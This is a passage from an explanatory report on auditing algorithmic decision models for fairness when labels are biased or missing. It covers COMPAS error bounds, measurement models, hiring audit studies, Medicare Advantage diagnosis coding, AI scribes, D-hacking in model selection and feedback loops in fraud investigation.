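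In the second example, 40% of each group needs care. Everyone in group A attends a clinic, but only half of group B does. Doctors record the need of 90% of the needy people who attend and 10% of the needy people who don't. The model's inputs include attendance, so it gives attenders a score of 0.36 and everyone else 0.04. With a cut-off of 0.3, the organisation selects every attender and nobody else.

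| Group B | Attenders (selected) | Non-attenders (not selected) | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a label | 180 | 20 | 180 ÷ 200 = 90% |
| People in need | 200 | 200 | 200 ÷ 400 = 50% |

Group A's true positive rate is 100% both in the records and in reality, because the organisation selects everyone in the group. The records therefore show a gap of 10 percentage points when the real gap is 50. The true positive rate understates the gap because doctors rarely record the needs of the people the model passes over.

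The model is again perfectly calibrated to the label. The impact ratio of 0.5 would prompt further questions, but 360 people in group A and 200 in group B are recorded as being in need, so a lower selection rate for B looks reasonable.

### Why the records cannot settle the question

For any set of people with similar characteristics, and assuming no false labels,

recorded need = real need × share of needy people with a label

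The auditor can observe only the left-hand side. Among group B's non-attenders it is 4%, and very different situations could produce that figure.

| Group B's non-attenders | Need is common but rarely recorded | Need is rare but usually recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Real need | 40% | 4.4% |
| Share of needy people with a label | 10% | 90% |
| Recorded need | 4% | 4% |
| Group B's real true positive rate | 50% | 90% |

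The right-hand column is plausible, since healthy people have less reason to visit a clinic. If it is correct, the model serves group B fairly well. A larger dataset would give a more precise estimate of the 4%, and a better model would predict it more accurately, but neither could split it into its two parts. Statisticians call the real rate of need "not identified". For the same reason, the auditor cannot tell from the records whether labels are missing at random, and therefore cannot tell whether the true positive rate is trustworthy.

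Selective labels, such as repayment records that exist only for accepted borrowers, create a similar problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that if the earlier decisions depended on information the model lacks, the data determine only a range for the model's error, even when the model is fixed and known. A lender could compare groups among accepted borrowers only, but *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* points out that these borrowers may look alike across groups while the full populations differ. The lender could also train a second model to fill in the missing outcomes, but that model's errors would distort the comparison.

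An auditor can make progress only by adding something from outside the records.

| Method | What the auditor must assume or supply | What the method provides |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating relative need | Labels go missing at random within groups, and similar people are equally needy whichever group they belong to | The ratio of need between groups |
| Sensitivity bounds | How many needy people lack a label | A range for each error rate |
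| Measurement model | How labels come about, with figures from other research | A corrected estimate for each person |
| Audit study | Fictitious people who differ only in group membership | The average bias in the decisions behind the label |
| Rubric | A list of everything that should count | A model with less information about group membership |

### Estimating relative need

Victims of violence by a partner often do not report it, so medical records understate how common it is. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) introduces a method, PURPLE, that can still estimate how many times more common a condition is in one group than in another, without estimating how common it is in either.

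In the random-recording example, the recorded rate among higher-need people is 54% in group A and 36% in group B. Among lower-need people it is 18% and 12%, so the ratio is 1.5 in both cases. If similar people are equally needy in both groups, doctors must be 1.5 times as likely to record need in A. Group A has 360 labels and group B has 240, which is also a ratio of 1.5, so the difference in recording explains the whole difference in labels and the groups are equally needy. The level of need remains unknown because different recording rates could produce the same data. For example, recording rates of 60% in A and 40% in B would fit if the real chance of need were 90% for higher-need people and 30% for lower-need people.

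The method gives the wrong answer in the clinic example because recording depends on attendance, which breaks the assumption that labels go missing at random within each group. People who attend have the same recorded rate in both groups, so doctors appear to record need equally well in each. The whole difference between 360 and 200 labels would then be treated as a difference in need, making group A appear 1.8 times as needy.

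### Setting bounds on the error rates

An auditor who does not know who the unrecorded people are can suppose that there are a certain number of them and work out the best and worst cases. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, derive the formulas. Let *T* be the number of people with a label whom the model selects, *M* the number with a label whom it misses, and *h* the number of needy people without a label. If there are no false labels, then

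lowest true positive rate = *T* ÷ (*T* + *M* + *h*)

highest true positive rate = (*T* + *h*) ÷ (*T* + *M* + *h*)

The value is lowest if the model misses all the hidden cases and highest if it selects them all. For group B in the clinic example, *T* is 180 and *M* is 20.

| Assumed hidden cases in group B | Possible true positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 50 | 72–92% |
| 100 | 60–93% |
| 200 (the real number) | 45–95% |

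The range soon becomes wide, but the auditor can still firmly conclude that the model favours group A, however many cases are hidden in B. Everyone in A is selected, so A's rate is 100%. The auditor may also be able to rule out the upper end of the range. B's real rate can exceed the recorded 90% only if the model finds hidden cases more easily than recorded ones, which Fogliato and colleagues consider unlikely. A model usually has less information about people who stay out of the records.

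Fogliato and colleagues applied the method to the COMPAS dispute. A popular defence of the score was that its error rates differed only because Black defendants reoffended more often. The researchers considered the possibility that the real reoffending rates were equal and the records differed because more White defendants had escaped arrest. For that to be true, about 12% of White defendants must have reoffended without being arrested.

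With ProPublica's figures, the formulas then give a false positive rate between 5% and 29% for White defendants, compared with 45% for Black defendants. The false negative rate would be between 37% and 60% for White defendants, compared with 28% for Black defendants. Both gaps remain wherever the hidden reoffenders fall on the scale, and under most arrangements they are larger than in the records. The error rates would therefore have differed even if both groups had reoffended at the same rate.

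Calibration turned out to be fragile. COMPAS passed a standard test of calibration by race, but it would have failed if 20 White reoffenders, all with a score of 8, had escaped arrest. If no more than a tenth of the White reoffenders at any score had escaped arrest, it would have taken 30. Undetected reoffending can also make a fair score look biased. A risk score that the researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing records seemed to overestimate the risk of White offenders, but this apparent bias would disappear if 6.9% of White reoffenders had escaped arrest.

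A figure such as 6.9% is useful because the auditor can compare it with outside evidence, such as surveys in which people report their own offences. The direction of the error matters as much as its size. The main analysis assumes that the extra hidden offenders are White, which fits the evidence on drug crime, but the police records of robbery and assault discussed earlier suggest the opposite. An auditor should therefore run the calculation under both assumptions.

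The extreme cases are also pessimistic. When Fogliato and colleagues simulated more natural patterns of arrest, the hidden reoffenders were spread across the range of scores. But no one could rule out the extremes from the records alone.

Fawkes and colleagues turned this approach into software. The auditor draws a diagram of what influences what, states any further assumptions, and sets a limit on the amount of error. The program then searches for the highest and lowest values of a fairness measure that fit the data. On COMPAS, it reproduced the earlier bounds. When the researchers added the assumption that labels go missing at random within each group, the range for the false negative rate shrank to a single value. They warn that an unrealistic assumption can create a false sense of security, and advise auditors to start with as few assumptions as possible to see which ones drive the result.

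The software can also handle several problems at once. Fawkes and colleagues checked 14 datasets commonly used in fairness research for three problems: flawed labels, people missing from the data, and outcomes that the organisation's own policies had influenced. For example, a bank that charges one group higher interest may cause some of the defaults that its model then predicts. Every dataset had at least one problem, and about 60% had all three.

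For a model trained to have equal error rates on an income dataset, the upper bound on the gap between groups reached the highest value the measure can take when up to 5% of labels were wrong and 5% of people were missing. Across the datasets, comparisons of selection rates were the most robust to such problems, followed by comparisons of error rates and then precision. This ranking is a poor guide to which measure to use, because selection rates are robust only in that they ignore the outcome. In the health-care study, selection rates pointed in the wrong direction.

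### Modelling how the label comes about

Bounds allow for every possible pattern of missing labels. An auditor who knows something about how people get labels can learn more from a measurement model, which treats the intended outcome as unknown and describes how it produces the label.

In its simplest form, this means dividing recorded need by the recording rate. If other research shows that doctors record 10% of the need among people who don't attend the clinic, the non-attenders' real rate of need is 0.04 ÷ 0.10 = 40%. The result depends heavily on this outside figure. A recording rate of 20% would imply a real rate of 20%, and a recording rate of 5% would imply 80%. The auditor can also calculate the recording rate at which the decision would change. If the organisation wants to help everybody whose real chance of need is at least 30%, the non-attenders qualify as long as doctors record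 no more than about 13% of their need. Finding out whether the recording rate is above or below 13% may be much easier than estimating it exactly.

*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* develops fuller versions. In Bayesian statistics, the analyst starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown, called a prior, and uses the data to narrow it. When the data contain no information about an unknown, as with the recording rate, the result depends almost entirely on the prior.

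One of these models predicts diabetes from doctors' diagnoses. It assumes that people have diabetes once its severity passes one threshold but are diagnosed only once it passes a higher one, which is higher still for uninsured people. The researchers could not learn these diagnosis thresholds from the diagnoses, so they set them using published estimates of how many people with diabetes are undiagnosed in each group. Blood tests from the survey let the researchers check the model's predictions, which closely matched the real rates for both insured and uninsured people. Adding insurance status to an ordinary model trained on the diagnoses made its predictions worse, because the model treated uninsured people's lack of a diagnosis as a sign of good health.

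The researchers also returned to the simulated example in which heavier policing leads to more arrests for the same behaviour. Their measurement model predicted offending better than ordinary models, whether or not those models used policing data, and nearly as well as a model trained on the true outcomes. The test was favourable because they had centred the key priors on the values used to create the data. When they gave the model the wrong value for the link between policing and offending, its errors again varied systematically with the level of policing. Nobody knows the right value for real neighbourhoods, so for crime the method is more useful for showing how much predictions depend on such assumptions than for correcting those predictions.

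### Using fictitious applicants to measure the bias

Employers' records do not show whether older applicants get fewer interviews because they are less suitable or because employers discriminate. In an audit study, researchers send employers fictitious CVs that are equally strong on average for each age group, so a difference in the response rate measures discrimination.

Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, used data from an earlier study that had sent 40,208 fictitious CVs to 13,371 openings for retail sales, administrative, cleaning and security jobs in 11 American cities. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict the callbacks, as a firm might to automate its hiring.

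The audit study reveals the average bias in the labels but not which labels are wrong. To choose which ones to change, Sariola and colleagues estimated how much being young would raise each applicant's chance of a callback. They then removed callbacks from younger applicants and gave callbacks to older ones until the rates were equal, aiming to change the labels that age had most probably decided. (The published algorithm picks the older applicants with the *smallest* estimated effect of age, which does not match that description.)

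Changing a few labels can have a large effect on a fairness measure. In one example, each age group has 100 applicants without a callback, and a model wrongly selects 30 of the younger ones and 20 of the older ones, so the false positive rates differ by 10 percentage points. Correcting 20 labels in each group could change the rates to 45 out of 120 for younger applicants and 5 out of 80 for older ones, a gap of 31 points.

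They then tested the common remedy of deleting older applicants without a callback from the training data until both age groups have the same callback rate. The table shows the younger group's false positive rate minus the older group's, in percentage points, for one type of model. A positive figure means the model favours younger applicants.

| Training data | Tested on original labels | Tested on repaired labels |
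|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.8 | – |
| Callback rates equalised by deletion | −3.1 | 4.2 |
| Labels repaired | – | 1.7 |

The remedy seems to have overcorrected when measured on the original labels, favouring older applicants, but on the repaired labels the same model still favours younger ones. When the researchers doubled the discrimination in the data, the two figures for the deletion method moved further apart, to −3.8 on the original labels and 13.3 on the repaired ones. Real applicant pools may pose a further problem, because age can be related to qualifications. The researchers simulated this by making 90% of younger applicants but only 10% of older ones Spanish speakers, a skill that employers favoured. For a neural network trained with the deletion method, the figures were −11 and 27.

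The repaired labels are estimates, and nobody knows how good the fictitious applicants would have been at the job. Training and testing a model on labels repaired in the same way also favours that repair method, so the 1.7 probably makes it look better than it is. The models were also weak. Given one applicant with a callback and one without, the model trained on unchanged data ranked them correctly only about 58% of the time. The safest conclusion is that the original labels could not show whether the remedy had worked.

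The method also depends on knowing that the two groups should have equal callback rates, which is true here only because the researchers designed the applicants that way. An employer who equalised the labels of real applicants would be assuming what the audit study was meant to establish. It would be more cautious to use the study's estimate of average bias as the amount of error in a sensitivity analysis.

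### Restricting the model to a rubric

An organisation may be able to reduce the harm from a biased label without measuring the bias. In the random-recording example, the model ranked group B too low because its inputs distinguished the groups. A model whose only input was whether each person belonged to the higher-need or lower-need half would give 0.45 to the higher-need half of both groups and 0.15 to everyone else. These scores rank people in the right order, even though the labels are as biased as before.

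Isley and colleagues pursued this idea with their admissions model, which used 396 criteria. They started from the admissions officers' scoring guide and used a language model to extract the relevant facts from each application. Of the criteria, 335 came from transcripts (such as grades in particular subjects), 39 from letters of recommendation, 14 from essays and 8 from CVs. When the model's scores differed sharply from the officers' judgements, the researchers asked the officers what it had missed and revised the list. A second model could tell a random man from a random woman only 61.7% of the time using the resulting inputs, compared with 99.6% using the original text.

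The researchers compared the rubric with other ways of handling the bias they had added to the labels. Removing gendered words left enough traces for the model to reproduce much of the bias. Making every input uncorrelated with gender pushed the admitted class towards the proportions of men and women who had applied, even though the female applicants were better qualified on average. Averaging each applicant's scores as a man and as a woman guaranteed that a paired test would show no difference. But it also removed a tendency to favour women that had compensated for missing information, so the model admitted fewer women and a weaker class. At every level of bias, the rubric produced the class with the best gender balance and the highest true scores.

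Isley and colleagues argue that limiting a model to the rubric's inputs works because the admissions officers based their scores almost entirely on what the rubric covers, so the remaining information in the text helps to predict only the bias. When the researchers added the text inputs to the rubric, the model matched the biased labels more closely and the true scores less closely. The argument fails if the rubric leaves out something important. Models that used random subsets of the inputs still showed almost no gender gap in a paired test, but the fewer inputs they had, the weaker the class they admitted.

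The "true" scores in these experiments were the officers' own, which may be biased. The researchers therefore repeated the exercise, replacing those scores with the first-year quantitative grades of students who enrolled in 2024. They again added bias in favour of men, and the rubric model again chose students with better real grades than the model using text inputs did. This check could cover only students the programme had already admitted.

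A rubric would not help in the clinic example. The model already gives attenders from both groups the same score, so hiding group membership changes nothing. Group B loses out because attendance affects who gets a label, and a doctor could reasonably include past clinic visits in a rubric for extra care. The same weakness explains why the admissions rubric model chose a weaker class than the model using text inputs when the labels were biased enough towards certain degree subjects.

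Isley and colleagues describe how this could harm women. If female applicants do more public service and the officers' scores are biased against women, the model may learn to give public service too little weight. A paired test would not reveal the problem, because changing an applicant's name and pronouns leaves their public service unchanged.

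## Detecting gamed metrics

A valid label or fairness measure can stop measuring what it was meant to once people or software start optimizing for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. In a decision model, this optimization can come from training, from the staff who create the records, or from developers choosing between finished models.

### Training that pushes the proxy too far

A proxy label usually reflects both what an organisation cares about and how the record was produced. Medical costs, for example, depend on both illness and access to care. A crude model of costs may improve mainly by learning about illness, but once it has learned most of that, further gains have to come from other influences on cost, such as access. Two earlier examples show the result. In the policing simulation, an extra input improved predictions of arrests but worsened predictions of offending. Among anaemia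 models of one type, the model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at finding people whose blood already showed the disease.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes the extreme case. Suppose a court measures a model's accuracy on past applicants, whose outcomes it knows, and its selection rates on more recent ones. A rule that selects every past applicant with a good outcome and every recent applicant gets a perfect result on both tests, but is useless. A court would reject such a rule, but no sharp line separates it from ordinary machine learning. For example, a standard model that copies the label of the most similar past case also makes no mistakes on its own training data.

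A developer can watch for gamed metrics by testing how well each version of a model predicts both the label and a reference measure, separately for each group. If predictions of the label keep improving while predictions of the reference measure get worse for one group, further training is harming that group. Choosing the version that does best on the reference measure turns that measure into a target too, so the developer should hold back some of the reference data for a final test.

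### Diagnosis coding in Medicare Advantage

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays private insurers to cover anyone who chooses a Medicare Advantage plan. About 34.9 million people had one in 2025. The payment for each member depends on a risk score, which a model calculates from age, sex, recorded diagnoses and a few other facts.

The government fits this model to data from traditional Medicare, where doctors need to record only the diagnoses that support the services they bill for. It then uses the model to pay insurers, who earn more for many of the diagnoses they add. The same diagnosis may therefore predict less spending among the insurers' patients than in traditional Medicare.

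*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, gives the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure. A plan that receives $12,000 a year for an average person would receive $10,943 for him. If the insurer then searches his medical records and adds a diagnosis of morbid obesity, the payment rises to $12,911, although his health and care have not changed. Insurers can also add diagnoses through health risk assessments, questionnaires that their contractors often carry out in members' homes.

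*The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimates that more intensive coding made Medicare Advantage enrollees' risk scores about 14% higher in 2024 than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. It projects that the gap will fall to 10% in 2026, mainly because a new version of the risk model reduces the effect of coding differences. The law requires the government to cut all Medicare Advantage risk scores by at least 5.9%, but that still leaves them about 4% too high, which adds $22 billion to payments in 2026.

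A uniform cut corrects some insurers' scores too little and others' too much. In 2024, eight insurers had scores more than 20% above the traditional level, while 16% of members were in plans whose excess was smaller than the cut. An insurer that records cautiously therefore loses money to compensate for others.

Studies using other methods also find a large effect. Kronick, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage*, put the average risk score at 1.26 in 2021, versus 1.07 for a comparable group in traditional Medicare. Curto, Politzer and colleagues (2025), in *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage*, used death rates as a reference measure because adding diagnosis codes does not change them. They estimated that scores in 2014 were inflated by 8.4% on average, with a range of 1.1% to 22.2% among the 20 largest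 contracts.

None of these figures measures fraud. Some of the extra diagnoses are real conditions that doctors in traditional Medicare had no reason to record. MedPAC (2026) also acknowledges in a summary of its method that, after adjusting for demographic differences, it attributes higher scores to coding rather than worse health. If private plans' members are sicker, its estimate is too high.

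### Which patients lose

*Medicare Advantage*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), looked for diagnoses that appeared only in health risk assessments or in reviews of records linked to them. These diagnoses brought insurers an estimated $7.5 billion for 2023. They involved 1.7 million people whose records for the previous year showed no visit, test, procedure or supplies for the condition. The payment data cannot show whether a diagnosis was wrong or a person with a serious illness such as heart failure went without care.

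MedPAC estimates that higher payments to private plans will add about $175 to the premiums of each person on Medicare in 2026. Coding accounts for 29% of those higher payments, so its share would be roughly $50. People in traditional Medicare pay the higher premiums without receiving the extra benefits, such as dental cover, that the money helps to fund.

The evidence on protected groups is less direct. *Disparities in Health Care Spending and Utilization Among Black and White Medicaid Enrollees* points out that Black people on Medicaid have fewer recorded conditions than White people in the same health, because they use fewer services. More thorough recording could correct this, but searching existing medical records finds little about someone who rarely sees a doctor. If Medicare Advantage follows the same pattern, extra coding will widen the gap between groups in recorded illness. The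 study covers Medicaid, so it is only a reason to check whether this happens in Medicare Advantage.

Diagnosis coding can also undermine one of the repairs described earlier. In the 2019 health-care study, training a model on chronic conditions instead of costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients it selected. But where an insurer earns money by recording chronic conditions, the number recorded partly reflects the insurer's effort to record them. An auditor should find out who gains from a reference measure before relying on it.

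### AI tools that write the record

Recording can also change because the tools change. Many American hospitals now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. *Policy brief*, a commentary on these tools, describes how suppliers first promised to save doctors time and now promise more revenue through more intensive coding.

In 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents health insurers, published an analysis of maternity admissions that singled out hospitals where coding had grown fastest. HealthLeaders reports that these hospitals recorded anaemia after childbirth in 4.0% of admissions in the second quarter of 2022 and 12.3% in the first quarter of 2025. Blood transfusions, a common treatment for severe cases, rose by only 0.4 percentage points. HFMA, a healthcare finance association, reports that the recorded rate at hospitals with low coding growth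 rose only from 7.9% to 8.2%.

The fast-growing hospitals began at about half the rate of the others, so the first four points of their rise may have corrected earlier under-recording, but that does not explain the next four. BCBSA says the patterns "point to AI‑enabled coding", but insurers have an interest in that conclusion, and the evidence for it is mainly that the codes and the tools spread at the same time.

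TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement* covers a second analysis, in which outpatient visits shifted towards more expensive billing codes at six health systems that had adopted AI scribes. A researcher at the firm behind the analysis thought that doctors had probably been under-coding before. A study at UCSF, a university health system, also linked AI scribes to changes in coding and billing. Its lead author said it was still unclear how much of the change came from doctors providing more services and how much from coding differently.

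New tools can also cause a label to be recorded less often. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* found a depression code in 9% of visits with an AI scribe, compared with 11–12% in three comparison groups. Antidepressant prescriptions did not differ significantly. If a model used these codes as its label, patients whose doctors used the tool would appear to have less depression. If one group's clinics adopted the tool first, the change in coding would look like a difference in depression between groups.

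### Choosing the model that looks fairest

Developers can often train many models that are equally accurate but select different people, just by changing the random numbers used in training. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, warn that if developers try to reduce harm by choosing the model with the smallest gap between groups, that small gap may be luck. "D-hacking" is short for "discrimination hacking" and alludes to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result.

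Researchers trained four types of model on Boston mortgage records, using software meant to equalise the rates at which the model selected men and women, and repeated the test with ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, did worst on average, with a gap of 20.1 percentage points between the two rates. On its best division, the gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four types on that division. Logistic regression also did worst on average on a set of German credit records, with a gap of 9.2 points, but its smallest gap there was 0.8 points. A developer who ran the test only once could therefore have chosen the worst type of model in good faith. Running it ten times would also have allowed a developer to report only the best result.

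Black and colleagues then trained and tested models in one part of the Boston area and applied them to a more rural part.

| Type of model | Gap where the developer tested it | Gap in the new area |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.8 points | 12.1 points |
| Logistic regression | 8.7 points | 30.6 points |
| Random forest | 1.0 point | 5.9 points |
| Support vector machine | 1.1 points | 2.7 points |

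Every gap was larger in the second area, and the model that had looked fairest in the first was no longer the fairest. Checking accuracy would not have revealed this, because logistic regression was right 82% of the time in the first area and 92% in the second.

A little statistics shows how much of a small gap is likely to be luck. Suppose the models that a developer could train have real gaps averaging 8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Testing adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2, which is about what 1,250 people from each group would give. If both are normally distributed and the errors are independent, then on average

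real improvement = apparent improvement × *T* ÷ (*T* + *N*)

where *T* is the variance of the real gaps (1.5² = 2.25) and *N* is the variance of the testing error (2² = 4). Only 36% of the apparent improvement is real.

| Models tried | Measured gap of the chosen model | Its real gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 points | 8.0 points |
| 10 | 4.2 points | 6.6 points |
| 100 | 1.7 points | 5.7 points |
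| 1,000 | About 0 | 5.1 points |

Searching across models does help reduce the gap, so it is still worth doing. But a developer who tried 1,000 models could report almost no gap when more than half of the original gap remained. Testing the chosen model once on fresh data would show the real gap, subject to the usual error.

Long searches for less discriminatory models also bring diminishing returns. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly retrained models on credit and housing data. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap between groups by only hundredths of a percentage point on average, and in several cases gains were tiny after fewer than ten. Their method calculates an upper limit on the expected gain from training another model, so a developer can stop when that gain no longer justifies the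 cost and can show a court why.

### Following the proxy and a reference measure over time

Checking for gaming works best if it starts before anyone has a reason to game the metric, because the auditor needs a baseline. The first check compares the proxy with a reference measure for each group at regular intervals.

In an invented example, an employment agency uses a model to decide which clients get months of coaching and which get a quick referral to a vacancy. The model's proxy label is whether a client starts a job within three months. The intended outcome is lasting work, which the agency can check in tax records a year later. The agency then starts paying its advisers a bonus for each job start. It serves 8,000 non-disabled and 2,000 disabled clients a year.

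| Clients | Started a job, before the bonus | Started a job, after | In work a year later, before the bonus | In work a year later, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not disabled | 50% | 58% | 40% | 42% |
| Disabled | 30% | 42% | 24% | 18% |
| Everyone | 46% | 55% | 37% | 37% |

The bonus improves the proxy, job starts, especially for disabled clients, whose rate rises from 0.60 to 0.72 times that of other clients. But their rate of lasting work falls from 0.60 to 0.43 times that of other clients. This loss doesn't show in the overall figures because a small gain among other clients, who are the larger group, offsets it.

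The ratio of lasting jobs to job starts helps to locate the problem. If everyone in work after a year had started within three months, 80% of job starts lasted in both groups before the bonus. Afterwards, 72% lasted for other clients but only 43% for disabled clients. Advisers may have been placing disabled clients in short contracts. A model retrained on the new records would count those contracts as successes and could learn that disabled clients need little coaching.

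If the agency can look up only a sample, the fall from 24% to 18% would be statistically significant with 500 disabled clients from each period, but not with 200.

This check misses gaming that began before the baseline, and it detects nothing until the reference measure is available, a year late in this case. It also cannot identify the cause of a result. For example, a large employer of disabled people may have closed that year, so the agency should compare the results with those of offices that did not pay the bonus.

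### Keeping some measures out of every target

A reference measure stays useful only while nobody gains by changing it, so the organisation should reserve a few measures that it never uses to train a model, award bonuses or set a pass mark. In Medicare Advantage, treatment can serve as a reference measure for the diagnoses an insurer records, because members who really have those conditions should be receiving the usual drugs and procedures.

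Chang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage*, used treatment to check a new way of finding aggressive coders. They studied 128,455 people who moved from traditional Medicare into 427 private contracts in 2019, because these people's records from the previous year were made without the incentive. They compared how often contracts in the same local market recorded each condition, adjusting for members' earlier risk scores. In Los Angeles County, the adjusted rate for one category of diabetes ranged from 13% to 18%. They then combined the local comparisons into a national ranking, using a method that can also rank sports teams that have not all played each other.

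Under contracts with more intensive coding, patients received the relevant treatment less often for all five conditions tested. The treatment rate differed between adjacent tenths of the ranking by an average of 0.13 percentage points for diabetes with complications and 1.08 points for chronic lung disease. This is consistent with some of the extra diagnoses being empty, but also with an insurer diagnosing correctly and then withholding care. Chang and colleagues therefore recommend using the ranking to decide whom to audit, not to prove misconduct.

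In one simulation, when misreporting was uncommon and varied widely between contracts, auditing the top tenth of a fairly inaccurate ranking found 84% of it. Random audits would have found 10%. When misreporting was common and similar everywhere, auditing the top tenth found less than 20%. Comparing organisations with one another is therefore a weak test if they all game the measure to the same extent.

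Reserved measures have other weaknesses. If regulators began to penalise diagnoses without treatment, insurers could respond with a cheap prescription for each diagnosis. McWilliams, Weinreb and colleagues (2025), in *Use of patient health survey data for risk adjustment*, propose asking patients about their health. Coding affects their answers less, but some patients will not reply.

A measure that is hard to game can still be biased. Tradeoffs' *How a Medicare Payment Fix Could Worsen Disparities* describes an alternative payment method that would be harder to manipulate but still based on past spending. Medicare spent $574 less on Black beneficiaries than on White ones, and $1,462 less on Hispanic ones, so the new method could move money away from groups that already receive too little care.

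### Retesting on new data and at other levels

To detect D-hacking, the auditor tests the chosen model on data that wasn't used to choose it. Black and colleagues also recommend repeating the test on several splits of the data, reporting a margin of error, and keeping a record of every analysis. A regulator could go further and test models on a population that developers have never seen. Even a secret test set becomes less reliable over time, because developers who submit many models learn from the results, so the regulator has to replace it regularly.

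The auditor should fix the groups and the fairness measure in advance. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) distinguishes two tricks that fresh data alone will not expose. A developer can add or drop protected traits until the chosen measure gives a good result, or keep the traits and look for a measure that the model passes. As a safeguard, *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) proposes a "multiverse analysis", which reports results for all reasonable design choices instead of just one.

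Data collected before a metric took effect don't show how people will respond to it. Government staff estimated that the new Medicare risk model would have left scores only 1.5–2.0% too high in 2022, compared with 10% under the old one. But insurers in 2022 were still mostly coding for the old model. MedPAC estimates 4% for 2026, after insurers had time to adapt, although KFF notes that the two figures are not directly comparable. Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026), in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage and opportunities for further research*, call for studies of how insurers respond to the change.

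A gamed average may also hide disparities that appear when the data are grouped differently, as the hiring vendor's pooled results did. Medicare gives private plans star ratings for quality, and about $16 billion of payments in 2026 will depend on them. *Association of Medicare Advantage Star Ratings With Racial, Ethnic, and Socioeconomic Disparities* (Meyers, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) calculated separate ratings for different groups among 1.58 million members. Ratings were substantially lower for Black, Hispanic and poorer members than for White and richer members of the same contract, and the gaps were larger in contracts with better overall ratings. The study shows that a plan can earn a high rating without serving every group well, though it does not show that insurers gamed the ratings.

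Retesting on new data misses any error that the old data also contained. For example, if the label still counts honest mistakes as fraud, a fresh sample will reproduce the same result.

### Looking for a cluster above the pass mark

When many organisations report the same measure, comparing their results can reveal gaming that can't be seen in any single report. Impact ratios should normally be spread fairly smoothly on either side of 0.8. Suppose a regulator collects several hundred audits and finds 12 ratios from 0.78 to just under 0.80, but 30 from 0.80 to just under 0.82. If each of these ratios were equally likely to fall into either band, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.8% of the time.

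Some developers may have contributed to the cluster by searching for a favourable test or leaving failing audits unpublished. Others may have found a ratio of 0.79 and improved the model just enough to pass, which is what a pass mark should encourage. The regulator can separate luck from improvement by retesting the 30 models on new applicants. If the improvements were real, most of the ratios should stay near or above 0.8, while ratios that passed by luck will tend to fall.

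This check needs many audits, so it doesn't help an employer with only two models. It also misses anyone who games a measure well past the threshold. For example, a developer who searches long enough to report a ratio of 0.95 will not be in the cluster near the threshold.

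## Monitoring the model in live use

An auditor can run most of the checks described so far on past records. Once a model is in use, though, it helps determine which records exist. A benefits agency learns whether a claim was fraudulent only if staff investigate it, and the model now influences which claims they investigate. The resulting selective labels can mislead even an agency that tested its model thoroughly before launch.

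### Feedback loops

Suppose an agency pays benefits to two groups, A and B, of 10,000 people each, and 5% of each group commit fraud. The agency investigates a random 30% of group A and a random 10% of group B, and it detects every fraud among the people it investigates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who commit fraud | 500 | 500 |
| People investigated | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Frauds recorded | 150 | 50 |
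| Recorded frauds ÷ everyone in the group | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Recorded frauds ÷ people investigated | 5% | 5% |

A developer who treats everyone without a recorded fraud as honest will train a model that rates group A three times as risky as group B. If the agency divides its next 4,000 investigations in proportion to predicted risk, it will again investigate 3,000 people from A and 1,000 from B. It will find another 150 frauds in A and 50 in B, and the next model will learn the same threefold gap. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's selections produce the records that train the next model. If the agency instead investigates only the people with the highest scores, all 4,000 investigations will go to group A, and the new records will show 200 frauds in A and none in B.

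A more careful developer would train the model only on people the agency had investigated. That works here because the fraud rate among them is 5% in both groups, but it stops working when investigators use their own judgement to choose whom to investigate. If they investigated members of B only after a convincing tip-off, they might find 200 frauds among 1,000 people, and B would look four times as risky as A.

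### What random checks provide and cost

The agency can break the loop by investigating some people at random, whatever their scores. If it reserves 1,000 of its 4,000 investigations for this and draws 500 people from each group, it should find about 25 frauds in each. Samples of this size would very likely reveal a real threefold difference in fraud rates. With rates of 7.5% and 2.5%, for example, *z* would be about 3.6.

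Random selection also helps a developer correct the other records. If the agency knows each person's chance of investigation, the developer can give each investigated case a weight:

weight = 1 ÷ chance of investigation

In the table, each recorded fraud in group A then counts as 3.3 frauds and each one in group B as 10, which gives the correct total of 500 for each group. The correction fails for people who had no chance of being investigated, so the agency should give even the lowest-scoring claims a small chance of investigation.

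With fraud at 5%, 950 of the 1,000 random investigations would fall on honest people. If targeted investigations found fraud three times as often, the agency would also miss about 100 frauds that targeting would have caught. According to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, a contractor reviewed nearly 155,000 Universal Credit claims for about £42 million, or roughly £270 each. At that rate, 1,000 random reviews would cost about £270,000.

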